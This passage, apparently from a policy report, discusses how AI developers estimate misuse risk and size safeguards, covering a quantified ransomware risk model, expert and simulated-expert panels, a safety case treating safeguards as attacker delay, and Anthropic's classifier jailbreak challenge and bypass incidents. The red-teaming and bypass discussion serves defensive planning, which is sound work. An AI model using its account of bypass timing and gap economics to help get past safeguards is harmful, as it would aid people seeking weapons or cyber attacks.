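| Cyber classifier | – | Yes | – | – |
| Filtering of biology training data | Yes | – | Partly | – |
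| Biology uplift trial | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Cyber range | – | Yes | – | Yes |

The first three rows are shared if only hosted models are considered. When open-weight models are included, only incident response still has an entry in every column, and its role is limited. The developer can warn people, ask websites to remove versions altered for misuse, and learn lessons for the next model, but it can't withdraw the copies people already have.

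Most of the safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published are threat-specific. For example, filtering the training data leaves gaps in the model's knowledge, although a skilled attacker may be able to fill them with further training. Testing before release becomes more important because the developer cannot recall the model, and the tests have to allow for what attackers could do by altering it. Cutting specialised tests to fund account monitoring might be a sensible choice for a hosted model but a very poor one for an open model.

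Open models can be nearly as capable as the best closed ones in abilities relevant to misuse. James Zhang, who classified attackers by six attributes, cites OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical knowledge and problem-solving in biology.

Companies other than the model's developer can apply some safeguards. A company that hosts another developer's open model can check its own customers, though an attacker can avoid the check by running a private copy. DNA suppliers can refuse to make dangerous sequences whichever model the buyer has used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) stresses the need for such society-wide measures alongside technical ones. The same society-wide measures can be used however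 a model is released, but different threats need different ones, since screening DNA orders does nothing to stop ransomware.

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can run it like an open-weight model, without identity checks, monitoring or bans. These safeguards therefore all depend on protecting the weights. A developer that counts them as separate layers of defence will overestimate its safety against anyone capable of stealing the model.

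Developers who plan to publish their weights can still benefit from the shared measures by using them before release. NIST suggests offering a model through a hosted service before making it available to download. This lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model while there is still time to ban those users, fix the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights.

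## Estimating the risk in each scenario

A table of tests and safeguards shows which scenarios need each one, but not how much harm each scenario is likely to cause. A developer with a limited budget needs to know both to tell whether a cyber range that serves one scenario is worth more than monitoring that serves four.

Risk analysts in many industries estimate harm by multiplying how often a dangerous chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much damage follows. For AI misuse, Murray and colleagues count attackers and attempts separately, which gives four factors:

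expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose 100 criminals make ten attempts each in a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million of harm.

If AI then raises each of the four factors by 20 per cent, the harm rises to about $41 million, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is a little over two. Each change on its own is easy to miss. An uplift trial that measured only the success rate would need a great many participants to reliably detect a rise from 2 per cent to 2.4 per cent, even though the total harm had doubled.

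### One scenario worked through

SaferAI's cyber study applies this formula to all nine of its scenarios. Murray and colleagues published the full calculation for ransomware attacks on small companies by criminal groups of about ten people. They began with the baseline risk, which is the risk without AI.

Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so the researchers started from a rough total of 700 affiliates, the people or gangs who carry out attacks using someone else's ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size and skill, that 80 of the 200 attacked companies this small, and that 32 of the 80 both encrypted and stole data. About ten of the 32 would get in through a flaw in a public-facing application, as in the scenario.

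The researchers estimated in three ways how many attacks a group would attempt each year. The group's working hours would allow about 150, past successes implied 350, and the need for a ransom payment every month or so implied 400. They chose 200, giving the most weight to working hours.

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 goals, or "tactics". They kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack and no other step already accounted for it. They assumed two preparatory steps would succeed, then estimated the chance that each remaining step would succeed if the one before it had.

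| Step | MITRE's name | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | Initial Access | 60% |
| Running the attackers' code | Execution | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | Privilege Escalation | 70% |
| Finding valuable data and systems | Discovery | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | Lateral Movement | 65% |
| Gathering the data | Collection | 90% |
| Staying in contact with infected machines | Command and Control | 90% |
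| Copying the data out | Exfiltration | 85% |
| Encrypting files | Impact | 80% |

Multiplying the nine gives 6.4 per cent. No step has less than an even chance, yet more than nine attacks in ten fail.

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is the average ransom across all victims, assuming that 30 per cent of them pay $550,000 each. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year, with a 6.4 per cent success rate, succeed 128 times. At about $0.8 million per success, they cause roughly $102 million of harm a year.

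The researchers checked this estimate against criminals' income. If every affiliate earned as much per person as the members of these ten groups, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the estimate of total ransom income but can't confirm the separate factors, since twice as many attempts at half the success rate would bring in the same amount. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the harm.

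These figures are only the most likely values. The researchers thought there could be as few as one such group or as many as 40, each making between 75 and 500 attempts a year. Multiplying all the low figures gives about $29,000 of harm a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $16 billion. Neither total is much use to a planner, because the factors are very unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

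The study handles this with Monte Carlo sampling. A computer randomly picks a value for each factor, choosing more likely values more often, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows which totals are plausible.

### Adding AI to the estimate

The baseline comes from past attacks, but there is no comparable record for each new AI model. Murray and colleagues used scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as a substitute. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether an AI agent can find, exploit or fix real flaws in 25 software systems.

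The researchers tied each factor to one of the benchmarks and asked experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one. They repeated the question for harder tasks, which linked benchmark scores to risk across a range of abilities. Anyone who knows a new model's scores can then estimate the risk without consulting the experts again.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. Pairing ten factors with five tasks made 50 questions, though the researchers skipped any step that already had at least an 85 per cent chance of success. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop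 and each made a second round of estimates alone.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware engineer and a threat analyst. They used one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The sampling kept each expert's answers together. An expert who expects many more attackers may also expect higher ransoms, and mixing answers from different experts would hide that correlation.

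### Results for the nine scenarios

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest tasks the researchers had picked from each benchmark. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase with 2025 AI. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients.

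In the data breach scenario, AI raised the risk by greatly increasing the number of attacks, without improving their chance of success. In most of the other scenarios, it increased both. A developer worried about data breaches would therefore probably learn more from tracking how many people try to misuse its model than from testing how well the model breaks into networks.

To compare the four factors, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Because the formula multiplies the factors, each one's credit depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised each of the other factors by 10 per cent, the number of attackers would get 71 per cent of the credit. No single factor contributed most across all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor,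 because the simulated experts thought extra attacks would raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure.

AI helped most with the Execution, Impact and Initial Access steps of an attack, and the detailed results also include Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. Initial Access was one of the biggest contributors in many scenarios, but in others the estimated chance of getting in was lower with AI than without it.

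Murray and colleagues could not determine from the paired scenarios whether AI lets attackers switch to larger targets. They had no formula for such a shift, so they could only compare the numbers of attackers and successful attacks within each pair.

The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down, although they conceded that state spies could probably limit the problem. Part of the fall seems to come from how the experts gave their ranges.

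The average can fall even when a simulated expert predicts an increase. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The distribution the researchers used for quantities gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme, so the average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. If the expert puts the most likely number with AI at 11, with a range of 6 to 16, the average is 11, nearly a fifth below the baseline. The researchers saw the same effect in single factors of three other scenarios, so some of the reported increases may be too small.

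### Where human and simulated experts differed

Both kinds of expert estimated the small-company ransomware scenario, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each step | Close to the simulated experts | Within 6 per cent of the humans on average |
| Attackers, attempts and costs | Higher, with wide disagreement | Up to 70 per cent lower |
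| Uncertainty about stronger AI | Grows as AI improves | No clear pattern |
| Effect of solving harder tasks | Total risk keeps rising | Total risk sometimes falls |

Differences between estimates of each factor multiply, as uplift does. An expert who underestimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the harm per success by 70 per cent each would estimate less than 3 per cent of the true total. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

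The simulated experts were wrong to lower their estimates for harder tasks, because the researchers had told them to assume that the AI could solve all the easier ones. Some of their caution may also come from their instructions, since the description of one simulated expert, a network defence specialist, calls for conservative estimates of attackers' abilities.

The human answers are not a reliable standard either. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

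*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels because they are cheap and fast enough to keep up with changing threats, and because others can rerun them to check the results. Speed matters to a company that releases several models a year. But planners should use the same kind of expert, human or simulated, for every scenario they compare. If they compare a human estimate for ransomware with a simulated one for espionage, ransomware could look ten times as urgent merely because people estimated it.

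### Using the estimates to choose tests

Steps that AI makes easier in many scenarios are good subjects for shared tests. A test of whether a model can help someone break into a defended network is relevant to ransomware, sabotage and espionage, while a test on industrial controls is relevant only to sabotage.

The more likely a step already is to succeed, the less AI can increase total harm by improving it. If AI raises a step's chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent, total harm rises by 11 per cent. If it raises the chance from 50 to 75 per cent, total harm rises by 50 per cent. In the ransomware scenario, this is a reason to test Execution and Initial Access before Collection.

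A step can also hold attackers back by using up their time. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe an approach by Rodriguez and colleagues, who treat any step that takes at least a tenth of an attack's resources as a bottleneck and measure how much AI reduces the resources it needs. An AI that cut a step from weeks to an hour would let the same group attack far more companies, but if the step always works, it would look unimportant in a table of success probabilities.

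Planners can also use the estimates to find missing tests. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so measuring one of them better would not resolve that uncertainty. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities than about the chance of each step, and they disagreed more when the assumed AI was more capable.

Benchmarks can do little to reduce uncertainty about the number of attackers. Some of the experts thought the main barrier to entering the ransomware business was acceptance by a ransomware supplier, which may demand a large deposit, rather than technical skill. A planner would probably learn more about the number of attackers by tracking criminal groups than by running another hacking benchmark.

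A new benchmark would probably help most if it measured persuasion. The experts were very unsure whether an AI that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating a ransom, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests this.

### Weak points in the calculation

The lack of a test for persuasion also weakens the study's largest result. Phishing works by deceiving people, but the researchers relied only on simulated experts to infer AI's effect on it from tests involving hacking puzzles and software flaws. AI may well help phishers more than it helps other attackers, but the benchmark scores are poor evidence that it does.

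Converting a benchmark score into a level of ability is awkward too. BountyBench doesn't officially order its tasks by difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank 47 tasks and asked an expert to check some of the ranking. The best AI agent they knew of had found the flaws in the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and those from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

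The formula also treats the factors as independent of each other, which they often are not. Suppose the 100 criminals in the first example are really two groups:

| | Success rate | Harm per success | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weaker criminals | 1% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 50 stronger criminals | 3% | $1.5 million | $22.5 million |

The two success rates still average 2 per cent and the two harm figures still average $1 million, but the total is now $25 million instead of $20 million. It is higher because the criminals who succeed most often also do the most damage, which multiplying the averages doesn't account for.

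More criminals attempt an attack when it becomes more profitable, and companies spend more on security after heavy losses. Murray and colleagues held defences constant because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would. They also assumed that attackers could use everything the AI can do, so their figures describe the risk before any safeguards.

Even a correct average can hide the cases planners most want to prepare for. Twenty attacks a year costing $1 million each and a one-in-50 chance each year of a $1 billion disaster both average $20 million in harm a year, but they call for different safeguards. The researchers note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount.

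### Whether the two benchmarks still work

Cybench can no longer distinguish between the leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 17 per cent of its tasks, according to AI World. By April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had reported a perfect score at the first attempt on 35 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, also had a perfect score.

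Models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in capability. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models therefore looked similar, although the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners was much better at developing exploits.

A real model has therefore matched the hypothetical AI in SaferAI's study on the factors tied to Cybench, about six months after the researchers ran their calculations. Any stronger model will get the same estimate for those factors, no matter how much more it could help an attacker.

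It is less clear whether BountyBench can still distinguish between the leading models of 2026. The best agent in the study found only 12.5 per cent of the flaws, which left plenty of room for improvement. But Stanford AIMS Lab's public table of scores, *BountyBench*, covers just ten agents, and there seem to be no published scores for the 2026 models. Given how quickly models have mastered other tests, planners shouldn't rely on BountyBench until someone has checked.

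Harder tests are available. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released one in June 2026 that includes tasks such as reaching a restricted network. SaferAI can't simply replace Cybench with it, because the experts gave their estimates for particular Cybench tasks and would have to answer a new set of questions. Models might also master the new test within months.

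### Whether to estimate in numbers at all

Murray and colleagues suggest using their estimates to compare risks and set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Even the comparisons need care, because the narrowness of the simulated experts' ranges may alone have turned an increase into a decrease.

They publish numbers anyway so that other people can check them and say exactly where they disagree. Nobody can disprove a company's prediction that a model will "significantly" increase cyber damage, but if the company predicts a tenfold increase and damage stays flat, critics can look for the mistake in each factor. Regulators can also set numerical limits. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

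Even if all this is right, multiplying factors may be a poor way to estimate the total damage. Experts may agree on every factor and still disagree completely about the total because of something the formula leaves out, such as how companies will respond to the first wave of attacks. Asking experts to estimate the total directly lets them take such things into account.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI models had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

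A fivefold increase is a strong argument for spending more on biological safeguards, but it doesn't show which ones to fund. The experts could have expected more attackers, more competent attackers or deadlier results, and each may have imagined a different attack. Estimating each factor separately makes it easier to have all the experts consider the same attack, and it shows where a safeguard might do the most good.

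Planners could sensibly ask experts to estimate the total risk first and then each factor, so that the factors do not influence the total. If the product of the factors is far from the direct estimate, the experts can explain what the formula leaves out.

Risk estimates may also need less precision than either method appears to offer. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that replaces exact probabilities with bands spanning orders of magnitude. The difference between a scenario that costs $80 million a year and one that costs $120 million will rarely change a budget, but the difference between $100 million and $10 billion should.

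The best check would be to compare the estimates with what actually happened. The calculations for current AI assumed that attackers had full use of the best models of October 2025, and there have been many ransomware attacks since then. The comparison would be imperfect, because safeguards limit what attackers can get from these models and defenders use AI too. But the human experts' estimates sometimes differed from the simulated experts' by more than a factor of ten, so even rough figures on payments and recovery costs at small companies might show which group was closer.

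## Deciding how strong a safeguard must be

Risk estimates help a developer decide which scenarios deserve attention, but not when to stop strengthening the safeguards against them. Planners have mostly used one of three stopping rules: prepare for the worst attacker they can think of, prepare for one attacker they define in advance, or add protection until the expected harm falls below a limit.

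### Worst cases, reference attackers and harm limits

The Pentagon prepared for a bounding worst case when it sized its forces against the Soviet Union. Davis calls this a "trick" that had stopped working more than a decade before he wrote. Defense secretaries knew that their forces would fight in wars unlike the standard ones, but the planning system treated the illustrative scenarios as the real ones. Davis accepts that people need a concrete scenario to plan seriously, but he objects that planners achieved this concreteness by ignoring uncertainty, and that doing so had serious drawbacks.

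Planning for the worst attacker works even less well for AI misuse, because no attacker is the worst in every respect. An intelligence service might steal the model's weights, while a novice opens an account, so a defence against one may do nothing to stop the other. Planners can also always imagine an attacker with more money, so the rule sets no limit on how strong an attacker they should plan for.

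A fixed reference attacker solves that last problem. Nuclear regulators use a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defend against. Each of RAND's security levels for model weights similarly corresponds to an attacker of a stated capacity. Operators know what to build, and inspectors can check it. But this approach doesn't account for how many attackers exceed the description or how much harm they would do, so a company that meets the standard has no reason to go further. If the regulator slightly underestimates attackers, a safeguard can pass every test and still fail in use.

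A limit on expected harm accounts for all attackers at once, including how many there are and how likely each is to succeed. It also lets a developer compare a stronger safeguard with other ways of reducing the same harm. But it requires numbers that hardly anyone has, and somebody must choose the limit.

### Counting a safeguard as lost time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could apply a harm limit to the safeguards on a hosted AI assistant. Safeguards usually slow attackers down rather than make misuse impossible, and most attackers will spend only a limited amount of time trying.

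The paper considers only novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt begins to count when a novice has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route in question. The calculation assumes that nobody succeeds sooner. Its basic form is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

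The average is over the different amounts of time that novices are willing to spend. If *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the harm per success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of time spent, then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer works this out with no AI model, with an unguarded model and with the guarded model. The uplift is the result with the guarded model minus the result with no AI. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm, how much time novices will spend and their chances of success without AI. Capability evaluations help the experts estimate the chances of success with an unguarded model.

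Safeguards enter the calculation only as a delay. Suppose a novice needs answers to *r* requests and can make use of *Q* answers a day, so that the work takes *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards for all *r* requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

For example, a novice who makes two requests a day needs 30 days to make 60 requests. If the safeguards add another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the chance of success they would have had after 30 days with an unguarded model.

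To measure the delay, threat specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent the route. A red team, people hired to attack the system, then tries to get useful answers to them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unguarded model's answer) and records how long it took to get. Banning the testers' accounts would keep interrupting the work, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban.

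Several of these arrangements deliberately favour the attacker. The developer hires testers who are more skilled than novices, pays them for succeeding, and lets them work through the requests in whichever order is easiest. It also avoids testers who own shares in the company, since they would profit if the model went on sale.

### A case with 100 attempts a year

The paper's numerical inputs are on a companion website, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year, each success causes $1 billion of harm, and the safeguard delays everyone by two months.

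| Time the novice will give | Share of novices | Chance without AI | Chance with unguarded model | Chance with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Three months | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Twelve months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.14** | **0.95** | **0.49** |

Novices with three months lose two and get one month of useful help, so their chance is 0.1 per cent, the same as with one month of using an unguarded model. Novices with twelve months still get ten months of useful help.

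The safeguard cuts the uplift from 0.81 successes a year to 0.35. The twelve-month novices make only a tenth of the attempts but account for 0.45 of the remaining 0.49 successes a year. They account for all the remaining uplift, because everyone else now does no better than they would without AI.

Suppose also that six months with an unguarded model gives a 3 per cent chance of success. The three stopping rules would require quite different safeguards here.

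| Rule | Test the safeguard must pass | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding worst case | A twelve-month novice gains nothing from AI | Nine months |
| Reference attacker | A three-month novice gains nothing from AI | Two months |
| Harm limit | AI adds no more than $200 million of expected harm a year | Six months |

With a nine-month delay, the most persistent novices get three months of help, which gives them a 1 per cent chance of success, the same as if they had worked for a year without AI. The harm limit allows 0.2 extra successes a year, so a six-month delay just meets it. The two-month safeguard satisfies the reference-attacker rule but still allows $350 million of added harm a year. If the regulator had chosen a twelve-month novice as the reference, the same rule would have required a nine-month delay.

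A safeguard's strength also depends on whether it delays attackers once or repeatedly. If a safeguard adds two days of delay for every day of help, instead of two months at the start, a three-month novice still gets one month of help, but a twelve-month novice gets four months instead of ten. If the chance of success rises steadily between three and six months, the uplift falls from 0.35 successes a year to about 0.07. A red team that only timed its first success would wrongly judge the recurring safeguard to be much weaker, because the first useful answer would take about two days instead of two months.

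Safeguards that users can remove may matter for the same reason. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of releasing open weights, finds that skilled users can remove the default protections but that these may still deter opportunistic users. In the invented case, a one-month delay would stop every novice who would spend only a month trying. But those novices account for only 0.05 of the 0.95 successes, so the benefit would be small.

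Other measures can replace part of a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues point out that making society more resilient reduces either the harm from each successful misuse attempt or the chance of success, and that the same calculation can include this. If better preparation halved the harm from each success, the two-month safeguard would leave $175 million of added harm a year, which is within the limit. The developer could then ask whether the preparation would cost less than the extra four months of delay.

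### From a number to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a stated threshold. Clymer and colleagues support it with three others:

- the assistant can't add significant risk except by helping novices along the route studied
- the risk on that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards work and the company follows its own policies
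- the safeguards will remain in place and effective for as long as the model is available

The developer's policies matter because far more people can look for weaknesses after release than before it. The developer tests the safeguards before release and holds the model back if the estimated risk is too high. It keeps testing after release, and if a forecast shows the risk passing the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and expect each developer to substitute its own.

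The paper uses a simulation to check whether a developer that responds within one month is fast enough. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and then all the safeguards suddenly stop working. The risk climbs gradually because people who are partway through an attempt need time to finish. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so the developer has two months to spare.

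This result depends on inputs that were not published in print and on the assumption that the failure attracts no new attackers, though a failure that made the news probably would. The simulation also suits slow projects much better than quick ones. If an attacker can do serious harm within days, or with only a few answers, a response within a month comes too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases, which probably include many cyber attacks, for future work.

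### Anthropic's rule for its 2025 safeguards

Anthropic had to decide how strong its safeguards must be in May 2025, when it could not rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required such a model to have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which had to be robust against persistent attempts at misuse. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the safety levels in the original policy set out the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them.

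Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company decided how strong its safeguards had to be. Anthropic identified the routes by which AI was most likely to help attackers and put significant obstacles in them. It set no numerical limit because it lacked solid statistics to estimate the expected damage. It also rejected stricter readings of its policy that would have required blocking every route or stopping every attempt, arguing that the burdens would be out of proportion to the benefits.

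The argument depends heavily on time. Anthropic assumed that attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a brief gap in the safeguards would not help them much. The company worried most about publicly known bypasses that worked for most questions in the subject and still produced good answers. It expected such bypasses to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

That forecast can be converted into a delay of the kind Clymer and colleagues use. An attacker who needed 30 days of help, and could get it only on those days, would take between 150 and 300 days, so the safeguards would delay the attacker by roughly four to nine months. This overstates the delay if an attacker can get most of the answers in a single day, and Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how much harm a short period of help could do.

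Anthropic's best test results came from a public challenge using an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. The answers they got were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's. The classifiers Anthropic released were smaller and were meant to block fewer requests by mistake, so they may have been easier to defeat.

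Fifty hours is little more than a week of full-time work, which would hardly discourage somebody prepared to spend a year. Much of the protection therefore has to come from closing gaps quickly. Suppose an attacker needs twelve weeks of help and has to spend 50 hours finding each new gap:

| How long each gap stays open | Gaps needed | Time spent finding them |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 12 | 600 hours, or 15 working weeks |
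| Four weeks | 3 | 150 hours, or less than four working weeks |

Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, although fixing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. To learn about gaps in the classifiers, it offered rewards of up to $26,000 to people who reported them. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice has $30,000 to spend, so a novice willing to spend it all could in principle outbid Anthropic for information about a gap. Anthropic planned to watch for signs that this information was worth more than it paid.

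Anthropic examined several variants of the threat, but its rule still has the main weakness of a reference attacker. The company acknowledged that its safeguards protected less well against people who needed only a little help, or who approached these weapons in ways it had not concentrated on. It considered both cases less likely. If that judgement is wrong, the results of the challenge offer little reassurance.

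Other companies' standards can be even less definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, in which the test is whether the developer has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. The evaluation criticizes the framework for listing only possible ways to check safeguards against misaligned models, without stating what evidence would be enough. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the Clymer paper, argues in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that thresholds for measured safeguard strength would make release decisions more transparent.

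A numerical threshold would not have caught Anthropic's most serious known lapse, because the classifiers were not running. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not cover any traffic on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even low-level attackers.

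Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". The company raised that assessment in August, though to no higher than "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A developer needs to check Clymer and colleagues' third claim, that the safeguards will remain in place, as carefully as the red team's results.

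### Uncertain inputs and false alarms

Nobody knows how many people attempt this kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases, including biological ones, that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate a yearly rate. The experts in SaferAI's cyber study also disagreed widely about the numbers of attackers and attempts.

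In the invented case, expected harm rises in proportion to the number of attempts. With 20 attempts a year instead of 100, the two-month safeguard would leave $70 million of added harm and easily meet the limit. With 500, it would leave $1.75 billion. The added harm also depends on the mix of novices. If 20 per cent of them, instead of 10 per cent, were willing to spend twelve months, it would double, but extra novices willing to spend only one month would add nothing.

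In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied a harm limit of $1 billion a year to cyber attacks. They took the figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. Using their own provisional estimates, they calculated that safeguards for a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what unrestricted public access would bring.

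The result implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. That figure depends on an estimate that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm is proportional to that baseline, the permitted exposure could range from 0.75 to 7.5 per cent. Anterola and colleagues also note that the California figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify any number.

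Because of these doubts, they don't base their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards as soon as its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at all within a fixed computing budget. This is easier to check than expected harm, but it only determines when to strengthen the safeguards, so the developer still has to decide by how much.

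Planners often respond to uncertainty by choosing a cautious value for every input, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the overestimates compound. In the invented case, the six-month safeguard leaves $200 million of added harm, exactly the limit. If a planner doubles the estimates for the number of attempts, the harm per success and the added chance of success, the total becomes $1.6 billion, eight times the limit. The developer might then restrict a model that is acceptable by its best estimates.

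Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. People who have seen several false alarms may also ignore a real one. It would be better to calculate the result with best estimates first, then show how much each cautious assumption changes it. If the decision changes only when every input is set to its worst value, the safeguard is probably strong enough. If a plausible change to one input is enough to change the decision, the developer should find out more about that input or add protection.

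The lack of an agreed standard caused a public dispute in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government responded by placing export controls on Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

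Anthropic, which has a stake in the question, argues that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. It reports that many of the weaker models it tested, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, and that every one it tried could produce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also mistakenly blocks more harmless requests.

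To settle such cases faster, Anthropic and several partners have drafted a scale that rates the severity of a bypass from 0 to 4. A bypass scores 0 if it takes an attacker no further than existing tools would, so one rated severe can drop to 0 over a few years as ordinary tools catch up. For any other bypass, the score depends on how far beyond those tools it takes the attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

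Comparing a model with existing tools also makes how strong one company's safeguards must be depend on other companies' safeguards. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that protection varies greatly between companies and subjects, so an attacker whom one model refuses may be able to find another that will help. If an equally capable model has weak safeguards, a developer that doubles the delay on its own model may prevent very little harm. The developer could use the same reasoning to justify weakening its safeguards to match. If every company did that, the total risk would rise even though each could truthfully report that it had added almost nothing. For each threat, Anthropic's February report therefore assesses both the risk Anthropic's own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

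## Justifying the cost of specialised capabilities

A team or test that matters in only one rare scenario is hard to fund because in most years it appears to do nothing. Account monitoring catches some fraud every week, and its manager can report how much. But specialists who review chemistry requests may work for years without finding a real poisoner, and nobody can tell how many they deterred.

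Davis describes the same problem with military equipment. A superb new system that seems an obvious purchase may rank poorly against the alternatives because it helps with only one kind of mission, in unusual circumstances. Sometimes its supporters have been looking too narrowly. At other times planners decide that those circumstances matter enough to mark down the competing systems for failing in them, and they put the new system back on the list with a better argument for it.

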